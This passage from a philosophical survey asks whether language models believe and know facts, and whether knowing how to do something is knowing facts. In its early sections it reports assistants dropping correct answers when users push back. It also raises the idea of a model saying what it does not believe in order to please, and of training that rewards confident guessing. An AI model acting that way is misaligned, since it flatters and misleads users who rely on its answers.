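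Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. If a small change of wording switches a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, it is hard to say that the model believes either answer. For recent models and simple facts, wording may matter less than this objection suggests. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall performance, so a model could still have gained some correct answers and lost others when the wording changed.

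Pressure from users had a clearer effect, at least on earlier assistants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. A person who does this may have had no firm belief, may have changed her mind because she trusts the other person, or may have given in to be polite. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model could have a stable goal of pleasing the user and say things it does not believe. This would be more convincing if the original belief still guided the model's other behavior. For example, a model that had agreed the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin might still book a train to Paris for a user who wanted to visit it.

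They also suggest that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. This works well for goals, since a model can try to win at chess in one conversation and write poetry in another. It works less well for facts, because rewording a question would then be enough to create an agent with a new opinion about the Eiffel Tower. It also doesn't help with a model that changes its answer halfway through a conversation.

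Another objection is that the assistant is only a character. An actor playing a doctor can say that a patient has measles without believing it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it seems never to have had one object in mind.

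Ordinary facts are different in this respect, because a model that can easily recall the tower's location will say "Paris" each time. An actor who had to answer unscripted questions about measles would need to know something about measles. A network can likewise play a character and have real information about the world, though we may doubt that the network itself believes what the character says. The difference matters for cases like the assistant that gave a nineteenth-century number of US states. On a dispositional view, the character is the better candidate for the believer, because post-training has given the usual assistant fairly steady dispositions, whereas the same weights can produce characters who disagree about almost anything.

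On Schwitzgebel's view, belief involves dispositions to feel surprise or have other conscious experiences, so a network that is not conscious can't be a full believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require consciousness. They argue that if intelligent aliens visited us, we could plausibly tell that the aliens had beliefs without being sure they were conscious. They also say that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has not argued that his view explains more than a view that includes reasoning but leaves out experience.

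Even on Schwitzgebel's view, a network without consciousness could be a borderline believer if it had the right dispositions to act and reason. The idea of borderline belief seems useful whatever we think about consciousness. A model that can supply a fact about an obscure band when completing an article, but not when asked about it without the article, has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others. There may be no definite answer to whether the model believes that fact, even if it comes much closer to believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

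## When would a network's true belief count as knowledge?

Someone who feels sure her lottery ticket will win, and then wins, had a true belief, but she didn't know the ticket would win. Philosophers broadly agree that knowledge takes more than true belief, but disagree about what else it takes. Suppose a language model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or comes close enough to believing it. Whether the model also knows this may depend on how it acquired the belief, or on whether it can defend the belief.

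On the traditional account, a true belief must be justified to count as knowledge. Internalists think the justification must be available from the believer's own point of view, like evidence she could cite. Externalists think her belief only needs to be connected to the facts in the right way, even if she can't tell that it is. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that language models have neither beliefs nor justification, so crediting them with knowledge is a category mistake. But they define belief as a mental state that only humans and some animals have, which rules out belief in networks without examining any. They also set aside newer theories of knowledge, though they grant that one of them, reliabilism, "opens the door" to knowledge in machines.

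### A true answer from a false step

In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge. In a well-known case of this kind, John looks across a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal he sees is a dog, but there is also a sheep in the field, hidden from his view. John's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet he is right only by luck, and most philosophers say he doesn't know.

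A language model could be in the same position. Suppose a user who plans to visit Bled Castle, in Slovenia, asks which currency to bring, and the model's weights wrongly link the castle to Slovakia. The model retrieves "Slovakia", then that country's currency, and answers "the euro". The answer is true because Slovenia also uses the euro. Anthropic's researchers found this sort of two-step retrieval when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. We can suppose that the process usually works. If the model's other answers of this kind are justified, this one is too, but like John's belief about the sheep, it is not knowledge.

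The user can't detect the mistake from the answer. A researcher might detect it by finding features for Slovakia between the question and the answer, then replacing them with features for Hungary and checking that the model says "the forint". We usually have to take people's word for what they reasoned from.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a version of the Gettier problem that arises from how developers build agents. Common designs don't clearly separate what an agent has observed from what a model has generated. For example, an agent might ask for the time of the next train from a timetable tool that is only another language model making up a plausible answer. The agent then treats the time as something it has looked up. If a train happens to leave at that time, the agent is right and seems to have excellent evidence, but the evidence has no connection with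 the train.

### Ruling out luck

Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, don't require a believer to have evidence she can cite. They hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields truths. For a process $M$ and a class of questions $Q$, we can write its reliability as

$$R(M, Q) = \frac{\text{true beliefs that } M \text{ produces about } Q}{\text{all beliefs that } M \text{ produces about } Q}.$$

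People's eyesight can pass this test even if they know nothing about optics, and a network could pass it without being conscious or able to explain itself. But reliability alone doesn't exclude Gettier cases. The model's two-step retrieval could be right 98% of the time and still get the castle right by luck.

Other philosophers therefore require safety: the believer could not easily have been wrong, given how she formed her belief. Part of this is easy to test in a language model, because it usually picks tokens with some randomness and we can repeat the question. If a model gives a minor poet's birthday correctly in six tries out of ten, any of its correct answers could easily have been wrong. But the model that puts Bled Castle in Slovakia might correctly give "the euro" as the currency there every time. To see why its answer depends on luck, we have to vary the question too, perhaps by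 asking about the currency at other castles that the model puts in the wrong country. Deciding which questions are similar enough to count takes some judgement.

Virtue theorists say that a knower is right because of her own intellectual ability. Ernest Sosa compares her to an archer. If one gust of wind blows an arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. The castle answer looks like that shot. For Sosa, any quality that tends to produce more truth than error can be a virtue, including good eyesight, so a network might have some. Linda Zagzebski also requires the believer to be motivated by concern for the truth. Krzanowski and Lipińska object that we would have to redefine virtue before applying it to machines. That seems right about Zagzebski's version but not about Sosa's.

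Timothy Williamson thinks it is a mistake to look for an ingredient that turns true belief into knowledge. He takes knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it: to believe something is roughly to treat it as if one knew it. Knowledge can also explain behaviour that true belief doesn't. In his example, a burglar who knows that there is a diamond in a house may search all night. If he believes it only because someone told him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed, he may look there and leave, even though there is a diamond in a drawer. Similarly, the model might drop its answer about the euro if the user remarked that Slovakia has no such castle. A model that had placed the castle in the right country would have no reason to. Williamson offers no list of conditions for a network to meet, but researchers could look for this kind of persistence.

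### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists what they thought of them. They say that a model believes $p$, written $B(p)$, if it gives $p$ high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also define a stricter kind of belief, $B^+$, which requires the model to believe everything that follows from $p$ and nothing that implies that $p$ is false:

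$$B^+(p) \iff B(p)\ \wedge\ \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)]\ \wedge\ \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)].$$

The researchers recruited 105 respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half were philosophers, 36% were computer scientists and about a tenth were neither. The respondents read a story in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated statements based on the five definitions on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

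| Definition | A model knows $p$ if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | $p$ is true and the model believes it in the strict sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | the model's "knowledge bank" includes $p$ | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
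| Intellectual virtue | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | the model probably knows $p$, and the relevant things that follow from it, in the true-belief sense | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

A model can know something under one definition but not under another. Fierro and colleagues questioned a small version of Llama 3, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers are inconsistent, so under the true-belief definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the justification definition, because it could correctly explain the classification step by step, and under the prediction definition, because most mammals don't lay eggs.

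The inconsistency may be less serious than it looks. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation, like "birds fly", and a zoologist who knows about platypuses and penguins might still say either. Strict belief is also too demanding a standard for people, since someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic doesn't believe every theorem that follows from them.

The adapted justification condition has a different problem, since researchers might fully understand a model's inference and find that it is a bad one. If a model places a landmark in France only because the name looks French, understanding that inference gives us a reason to deny that the answer is justified. An explanation the model writes on request may also have little to do with how it reached its answer.

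The respondents' rejection of the "knowledge bank" is little evidence for or against Williamson's view, because the definition does not require that $p$ be true, while Williamson holds that people can know only truths.

The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge "empirically, in practice, now". Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. Asked whether language models *can* have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists. The others chose options such as "undecided" or "too unclear to answer". Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know anything, so most of the 54% who said language models don't have knowledge now must have had another reason.

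Fierro and colleagues conclude that most scholars accept knowledge in non-humans and that language models have the potential to know "in some sense". The second conclusion goes beyond the philosophers' answers, since more philosophers said that models could not know things, even in theory, than said that they could. The groups were also small. About 13 computer scientists said that models already had knowledge, and all the respondents were volunteers considering the models of 2024.

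### Instrumental knowledge

Some philosophers prefer to describe a kind of knowledge that suits language models. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant these models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the worldly knowledge that people have. L. A. Paul set out her own account of instrumental knowledge in January 2026. It has three steps:

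1. Some information guides action. Most of a language model's actions consist in producing words, so information about the Eiffel Tower guides its action when it leads the model to tell a tourist to go to Paris.
2. A system that uses information in this way has an instrumental belief.
3. The belief amounts to instrumental knowledge when the model's use of next-word prediction is reliable.

On Paul's account, language models can come to know things through next-word prediction, which critics often cite as the reason they can't know anything. Her account resembles reliabilism with a less demanding notion of belief, and it has trouble with the same cases. Information about Slovakia guides the model's answer about the castle, and the method usually works, so the account needs something more to avoid counting that lucky answer as knowledge.

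Paul's account of instrumental knowledge may also be too broad, since a thermostat's reading reliably guides the heating. Paul could accept that a thermostat has a little instrumental knowledge, or point out that a language model, unlike a thermostat, can use one piece of information in many different tasks.

Paul starts from the premise that language models seem to lack world models, which is disputed. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network trained to predict text "is learning a world model". The evidence varies from one network to another, as Othello-GPT and the taxi models show. But none of Paul's three steps mentions world models. If Othello-GPT reliably finds legal moves, it has instrumental knowledge of them whether it uses a representation of the board or a shortcut. Paul needs the premise only to argue that language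 models have *merely* instrumental knowledge.

World models still matter indirectly to Paul's account, because they can affect in how many situations a network is reliable. The taxi models often failed after detours, so on her account we could say that they knew the way only when they didn't have to take a detour.

### Reliable about what?

Engineers say that a language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. For a reliabilist, each hallucination lowers the model's reliability and so weakens the case that its true answers are knowledge. How much the reliability falls depends on which answers we count together. We can group an answer about an obscure band with other answers about obscure bands, with all answers about music, or with everything the model says. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such groups the generality problem.

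Calderon and colleagues' figures show how much the choice matters. Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and directly recalled about 84% of the tested facts from popular Wikipedia pages ($0.995 \times 0.846$) and 60% of those from rarely visited ones ($0.945 \times 0.633$). To count as recalling a fact, the model had to pass four questions about it. If its successes on the four were independent, it would pass a single question about $0.84^{1/4} \approx 96\%$ of the time for popular facts and $0.60^{1/4} \approx 88\%$ for rare ones. The successes are probably not independent, so the real rates may be lower.

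Suppose that those rates are right, that every failure is a false answer, and that a reliabilist requires 95% of the answers in a class to be true before any of them counts as knowledge. If she treats popular and rare facts as separate classes, the model knows the popular facts it gets right but none of the rare ones. If she puts equal numbers of both in one class, the average is 92%, and the same model knows none of them. If she averages over the questions users ask, and 19 of every 20 are about popular facts, the average is over 95%, and even the same model's correct answers about rare facts count as knowledge.

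GPT-5 and Gemini 3 scored considerably higher when they were allowed to think before answering. Thinking first also changes the process that produces the answer, so a reliabilist could say that a model knows a fact when it thinks before answering but doesn't know it when it gives the same answer immediately.

Failing to recall a fact is also different from believing something false. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, its reliability is 60%. If it gets the same 60 right, answers "I don't know" to 37 and gets only three wrong, its reliability is $60/63$, or about 95%. So a model can become more reliable without learning any new facts. Training can have the opposite effect by rewarding guesses. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't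 know".

If the class is as narrow as possible, containing only this question asked once, then reliability is 1 when the answer is true and 0 when it is false, so every true answer counts as knowledge. It would be better to group answers by how the network produces them. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to distinguish mechanisms for recalling facts from those for guessing. If so, a correct answer about an obscure band could count as knowledge when the model recalls it but not when it picks a likely name. This would give a principled answer to the generality problem if networks keep recall and guessing reasonably separate.

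A model that relies only on its weights cannot answer some questions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. The paper treats such outputs as knowledge claims that people can assess for evidence, though it denies that the model has any beliefs or knowledge. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but it leaves open what to say when the assistant has the tracking data and reports it correctly.

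In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) suggests that a network's outputs can carry knowledge when people train, test and correct it well, but that the competence belongs mainly to this wider practice, not to the network. Reliability often depends on such checks. A doctor's depends on medical schools, laboratories and colleagues who catch her mistakes, yet we still say that she knows what is wrong with her patient.

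### Can a sequence predictor know anything?

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that a language model on its own knows nothing, however good its answers are. When we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he says, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "the Shire" is a good way to continue a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned, and "little star" a good way to continue "Twinkle twinkle". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and the rhyme states no fact, but Shanahan argues that in each case the model only produces a likely sequence of words.

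Shanahan allows that a model might in some sense know which words tend to follow which. But a model that knows "Burundi" is the likely next word in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour does not thereby know where Burundi is. He argues that a believer must be able to tell truth from falsehood and update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and a bare model has no access to the world. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia does, but if we said that Wikipedia "knew" about Burundi, we wouldn't mean it literally.

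This argument is about the bare model, and Shanahan is more open to talk of belief in larger systems. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs, though he says a simple one doesn't. He would find talk of belief less problematic for a system that made claims about images, checked them and was trained not to repeat its mistakes. He also discusses SayCan, a robot in which a language model proposes actions and a separate module uses sensors to judge which of them are possible. He calls such systems more human-like in an important respect, but warns that SayCan uses language in only a few ways and did not learn it by talking to others in a shared world.

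Shanahan claims that a bare model's mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth, but his description of the model's task doesn't support so strong a claim. A network that has to predict the text of novels, nursery rhymes and encyclopaedias may do better if it keeps track of which statements are true, and researchers can look for signs that it does. Marks and Tegmark's truth direction may be one such sign. It could instead track common opinion, so it doesn't refute Shanahan's claim, but it does make the claim one that experiments can test.

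The comparison with an encyclopaedia also leaves out what a model does with the facts it stores. An encyclopaedia may contain, in separate articles, the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but a reader has to combine them, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku combined them itself.

As for updating, a person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting new beliefs and still know that Paris is the capital of France. Shanahan could reply that this person can respond to evidence while it is in front of her, and learned about Paris when her memory worked. But a language model can also respond to evidence in its prompt, and its weights changed during training. The remaining difference is that the bare model can't get new evidence for itself.

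*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes derivative from live answerability. A text-only model can have derivative answerability, because people corrected many of the texts it learned from and training may preserve the effects of those corrections. It has no live answerability, because changes in the world after training cannot affect its answers. Tools can supply live answerability. For example, a coding agent that runs its program and reads an error message can find and fix a mistake that nobody has made before.

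Many assistants now use such tools, so Shanahan's argument about bare models does not apply to them unchanged. But the tools help only with certain questions. Running code won't show whether Burundi is south of Rwanda, and Reynolds expects that having a model compare several of its own answers would mainly make them more coherent. A correction also needs a source independent enough of the original mistake. On this view, an assistant might be able to correct its beliefs about a program but not its beliefs about a poet's birthday.

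### Answering for reasons

A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as a person. But it can't say why it thinks the thing is red, and it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green". The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that calling a state knowledge places it in the "space of reasons", in which people justify what they say. On his view, a knower must be entitled to her claim and able to defend it. Robert Brandom develops this idea in his account of meaning, which he explains in terms of commitments and entitlements.

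Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses Brandom's account to argue that language models don't make genuine assertions. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it or withdraw it when others challenge her. A child learns to do this from people who treat what she says as right or wrong and hold her to it. Sambrotta argues that a language model learns statistical patterns and conforms to speakers' rules without following them. He calls its simulated assertions "degenerate speech acts". *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), which also draws on Sellars, argues that the models' outputs aren't knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment.

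One reply is that this requirement is too strict. A two-year-old seems to know that her cup is empty long before she can justify saying so, and a dog seems to know where its bowl is. Sellars's followers can say that we treat the child as a knower because we are bringing her into the practice of giving reasons, but that explanation doesn't cover the dog.

It is also unclear whether answering for a claim is an ability or a social status. If it is an ability, we can test for it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether Claude Sonnet's short answer about a government ban on AI boyfriends and girlfriends meets Brandom's standard for giving reasons. A longer exchange would be a better test, because someone could point out that two of the model's claims conflict and see whether it withdrew one of them and whatever depended on it. The assistants that gave up correct answers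 as soon as a user questioned them would have done badly on this test. But the ability is a matter of degree, and developers could improve it.

If answering for a claim is a status, improving a model may never be enough to give it that status, because people would also have to hold the model responsible. When an airline's chatbot promises a refund, a customer can demand the money from the airline, but it is hard to see what she could demand from the chatbot. Sambrotta thinks that in typical conversations a chatbot doesn't even have a clear principal, like the airline, to speak for.

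Such a status seems more important for assertion than for knowledge. A prisoner can know that she is innocent even if nobody believes her or would hold her to her word. A Sellarsian may reply that she could justify her belief if anyone listened, but this makes knowledge depend on her abilities again. Sambrotta's argument is therefore a stronger reason to deny that language models assert things than to deny that they know things.

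Brandom's framework doesn't settle the matter either. Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), an inferentialist paper that Sambrotta mentions, suggests that a system could have conceptual understanding without an animal's conscious awareness. Sambrotta replies that language models lack accountability as well as awareness. He also holds that behaviour alone can never show that a system is accountable. He then needs to say what else would, since we judge whether children have become accountable largely by what they say and do.

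### Learning from what people wrote

Most people who know that Burundi is south of Rwanda have never been to either country. They read it or heard it from someone else, and philosophers call this learning from testimony. If a person can get knowledge this way, perhaps a language model can too.

Philosophers disagree about what a reader needs in order to learn from testimony. David Hume thought that she needs reasons, drawn from experience, to think that such reports are usually true. Thomas Reid thought that she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it. A text-only model has trouble meeting either condition. It can compare texts about Burundi with one another but can't check them against the country itself, as Hume's view seems to require. Reid's view is about what people tell us, and nobody tells the model anything during pretraining. The algorithm adjusts its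 weights to predict atlases, jokes, lies and novels alike, whereas a person who reads in a novel that thieves have taken the Eiffel Tower to Berlin knows that she isn't supposed to believe it.

A model could learn to tell these kinds of text apart, since predicting text well depends on knowing what sort of document it comes from. Fierro and colleagues propose using a probe to test whether a model distinguishes reliable training data from unreliable data. If it did, and if changing its internal representation of reliability changed which statements it accepted, the model would be doing something like what a careful reader does. Hume would presumably ask how it learned which texts to trust. Agreement among texts is some evidence that they are reliable, but writers also copy one another's mistakes.

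The comparison with testimony works better for some facts than for others. Many people have had reason to check where Burundi is, and they would have corrected maps that put it north of Rwanda. If Burundi had been north of Rwanda, people would have written that, and a model trained on their texts would probably have given the same answer. Robert Nozick thought knowledge requires a link of this kind between a belief and the fact.

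Reynolds contrasts two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may produce it using a calibrated instrument, and repeated measurements and records can expose an error. A text-only model may produce the same sentence because similar numbers are common in laboratory reports. Both sentences could be true, but the model's doesn't come from anyone's measurement of the sample, so the model can't have learned it from testimony. The same is true when a model makes up a plausible citation and an article with that title happens to exist.

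## Is knowing how to do something a matter of knowing facts?

Someone who has never been to Africa can learn from a friend that Burundi is south of Rwanda. But if the friend explains how to swim, the learner may believe every word and still be unable to swim. This suggests that knowing how to swim is more than knowing facts about swimming, and perhaps something else altogether. If it is something else, a neural network might know how to do things even if it had no beliefs and knew no facts.

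Intellectualists think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Jason Stanley, a leading defender of the view, wrote in 2011 that "knowing how to do something is the same as knowing a fact". Stephens and Felix (2020) quote him in order to disagree in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*. Gilbert Ryle had called intellectualism the "intellectualist legend". He asked what distinguishes a clown who tumbles on purpose from a clumsy person who trips, when their movements may look alike. An intellectualist says that the clown's movements come from something he knows about tumbling. Ryle objected that a person can know all the relevant facts and still perform badly. In his example, a clever chess player teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim she can think of, and the opponent learns to recite them all but still plays stupidly.

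### Ryle's regress

Ryle's best-known argument is that intellectualism would make intelligent action impossible. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, discuss several ways to state it. Applied to chess, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a player makes a clever move, and so uses her knowledge of how to play chess.
2. If knowing how is knowing facts, she uses her knowledge of some fact, such as that a knight can attack two pieces at once.
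3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must first consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is also something she does, and she can do it cleverly or stupidly. She might think of an irrelevant maxim, or of a recipe.
5. To consider the right fact cleverly, she must know how to do so, and by step 2 this means using her knowledge of a second fact.
6. She must first consider the second fact, which requires a third, and so on without end. She could therefore never make the move.

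Most intellectualists reject step 3. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that when he leaves a room, he uses his knowledge that the door opens by turning the knob and pushing, but he does so automatically, without stopping to think about it. Bengson and Moffett add that sometimes a person applies her knowledge herself, as when she recites "righty, tighty; lefty, loosey" before unscrewing a bolt, and sometimes a process inside her may trigger it. She doesn't need further knowledge about how to apply it in either case. The editing experiments suggest that a matching key is enough to trigger an association in a language model's weights. If so, language models seem to use stored facts in the second way.

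Ryle could still ask why the right knowledge comes into play at the right moment. Brian Weatherson's example is a driver who remembers to check her mirror. She doesn't remember on purpose, but remembering is intelligent, and forgetting would have been stupid. If intelligent remembering also requires know-how, the regress starts again without step 3. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, replies that Ryle's own view has the same problem, since people can also use their know-how cleverly or stupidly. Any account of intelligent action needs some process that leads to it without drawing on more know-how. The regress therefore refutes only the view that skilled people consult facts before they act.

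A less famous regress, which Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll, is harder to answer. A pupil accepts that the museum is open if it is Tuesday, and that it is Tuesday, but doesn't conclude that the museum is open. His teacher tells him that if both of these things are true, the museum is open. He accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion. More facts of this kind won't help him. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference. An intellectualist can reply that the pupil doesn't understand the word "if", because anyone who understood it would be disposed to draw the conclusion. But this reply makes knowledge of some facts depend on an ability, which is much of what Ryle was arguing for.

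### Stanley and Williamson's view

Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. They began with language. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows the answer to a question, and the answer is a fact, such as that the station sells them. They argued that "Mary knows how to swim" works in the same way. She need not know every answer, just as someone who knows a single recipe knows how to make pasta. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, gives their view in a form that we can write as

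$$S \text{ knows how to } A \iff \text{for some way } w \text{ for } S \text{ to } A,\ S \text{ knows}_{\text{practical}} \text{ that } w \text{ is a way for } S \text{ to } A.$$

The subscript means that $S$ knows this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

Critics reply that English is a poor guide here. French speakers say that Marie "sait nager", literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for this sort of knowledge, and that verb never introduces a question or a fact. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, answers that these sentences could be true in the same circumstances as the English ones. She also thinks the best case for intellectualism isn't linguistic.

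Stanley and Williamson need the practical mode of presentation because of cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows, of some way to swim, that it is a way for her to swim, but she might drown if someone threw her into the pool. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A reader can know that Mark Twain wrote novels without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, because she doesn't realise that both names refer to one man. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the swimmer's movements as "that way", whereas the swimmer thinks of the same movements in a way that lets her make them.

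Many philosophers find the idea of a practical way of thinking obscure. Some suspect that a practical way of thinking about swimming is just the way people think about it when they know how to swim, which would make the definition circular. Stanley later tried to do without practical ways of thinking. He suggested that the beginner knows only how she could swim after training, whereas knowing how to swim requires knowing how she could swim in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick imagined a skilled swimmer who forgets how to swim but whose body has not changed. She could learn how she can swim in her present state by watching a recording of herself from the day before, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

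Pavese offers a more informative account, in which a practical mode of presentation resembles a computer program. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a system can execute, together with ways of combining them. To add 47 and 38, a child might add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 and write 8. She can represent the whole method practically if she can add single digits, write them down and carry. Being able to recite the steps isn't enough if she can't add 7 and 8.

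This makes the idea much clearer, but it also means that nobody can represent a task practically without being able to perform it. An anti-intellectualist will say that the child's ability to carry out the basic operations fully explains the child's know-how. Pavese can reply that the ability is only a condition for having the knowledge, just as being able to see colours may be a condition for having certain thoughts about red. The program comparison doesn't settle this, because a processor also has to execute its basic instructions without reading further instructions on how to do so.

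### Ability and know-how come apart

The obvious alternative to intellectualism, that knowing how to do something is just being able to do it, is too simple. Katherine Hawley gives the example of Susie, who wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she unconsciously taps the packet, and he can't stand the tapping. She succeeds every time she tries, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him. David Carr imagined someone who can make a series of arm movements that happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. If she has no idea that they spell anything, she doesn't know how to signal the poem.

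These cases are less of a problem for Ryle, because he didn't think every ability was know-how. On Bengson and Moffett's reading, he thought know-how was a disposition that comes from training, can be improved by further training, and shows itself in many ways. A chess player, for example, can show that she knows how to play by spotting someone else's best move. Susie's tapping has none of these features.

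Other cases seem to show that people can know how to do things they can't do. Boylan describes an imaginary Rachmaninov who has permanently damaged a finger. He remembers perfectly how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto but can no longer manage some of the runs. Alice, a ski instructor, can tell her students exactly what to do but can't do it herself. Stanley and Williamson say that people in cases like these know how to do the thing but lack the ability.

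Boylan thinks they are only partly right. Suppose Rachmaninov is planning a concert tour and hasn't worked out how to play the runs with his remaining fingers. It then sounds wrong to say he knows how to play the concerto, and if he masters it after months of practice, we would say he has relearned how to play it. It also sounds slightly ridiculous to say that Alice knows how to ski as she falls over for the fifth time. Boylan concludes that "knows how" has two readings, and only one of them requires ability.

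He adds that both readings keep some connection with ability. Carol hits a dartboard half the time when she aims at it, and it seems wrong to say either that she knows how to hit it or that she doesn't. Even if she later loses her hands, neither claim becomes clearly true. Simple ability views can't explain this, because without hands she definitely can't hit the board. Stanley and Williamson's view can't explain it either, since it implies that she never knew how. Boylan proposes that knowing how to do something is, roughly, knowing how you are able to do it or how you could have been able to. This is still a form of intellectualism, but the fact a person has to know is about her abilities.

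### Luck and degrees

If knowing how is knowing a fact, Gettier cases should arise for it too. Yuri Cath describes Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from a manual. Its disgruntled author filled it with misleading instructions, but Charlie happened to read one of the few accurate sets. His belief about how to change a bulb is true by luck, so it may not be knowledge, but Cath thinks he still knows how to change one.

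Intellectualists can question this judgement. It sounds almost contradictory to say that Charlie knows how to change a bulb but doesn't know that he should start by unscrewing the old one. Surveys don't support Cath's contrast either. In a study by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd, cited by Pavese, people were as willing to ascribe knowledge of facts as know-how when the surroundings made someone's success lucky. In her own study with Henne and Beddor, people withheld both about equally in standard Gettier cases. These results weaken the support for Cath's argument, though people may be judging such cases incorrectly.

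Both sides can agree that someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random doesn't know how to defuse it, because the performance itself succeeded by luck. Charlie's success isn't lucky in that way, because he can now change one bulb after another. Perhaps this is why he seems to know how, whether or not his belief counts as knowledge.

Ryle also argued that know-how comes in degrees and knowledge of facts doesn't. People gradually get better at swimming, but nobody partly knows that Ithaca is in New York State. Pavese replies that people can partly know who came to a party, by knowing some of the names, and that one person can have a better answer than another. A child who can add 42 and 35 but doesn't know what to do when a column comes to more than 9 knows part of the answer to "How do you add?" This reply works well when one person knows more steps than another, but less well when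 both know the same steps and one makes fewer slips. The intellectualist has to say that the more reliable person has a better practical representation of the steps, and then reliability seems to be part of what "better" means.

### Learning without remembering

In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of the brain of a patient known as H.M., including the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. In a study that Brenda Milner reported in 1962, he practised tracing the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror, which is hard at first. He improved over ten trials, although he couldn't retain new facts about the task.

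Many psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts and events, from procedural memory, which holds skills and habits. If H.M. improved through procedural memory alone, and all knowledge of facts is declarative, then some know-how is not knowledge of facts. Stephens and Felix consider intellectualism implausible on psychological grounds, and quote Michael Devitt's claim that psychologists "speak with one voice" in separating the two kinds of memory.

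Pavese, Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer answer that H.M. couldn't do the task intentionally until someone explained it to him again at the start of each trial. They conclude that his know-how had a declarative part as well as a procedural one. But if he got the same instructions each time, those instructions can't explain why he did better on the tenth trial than on the first. Whatever improved, he retained it without being able to recall the training. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that know-how involves more than declarative knowledge. Other intellectualists say either that the procedural part is only a precondition of know-how or that it is a practical representation of the kind they already believe in.

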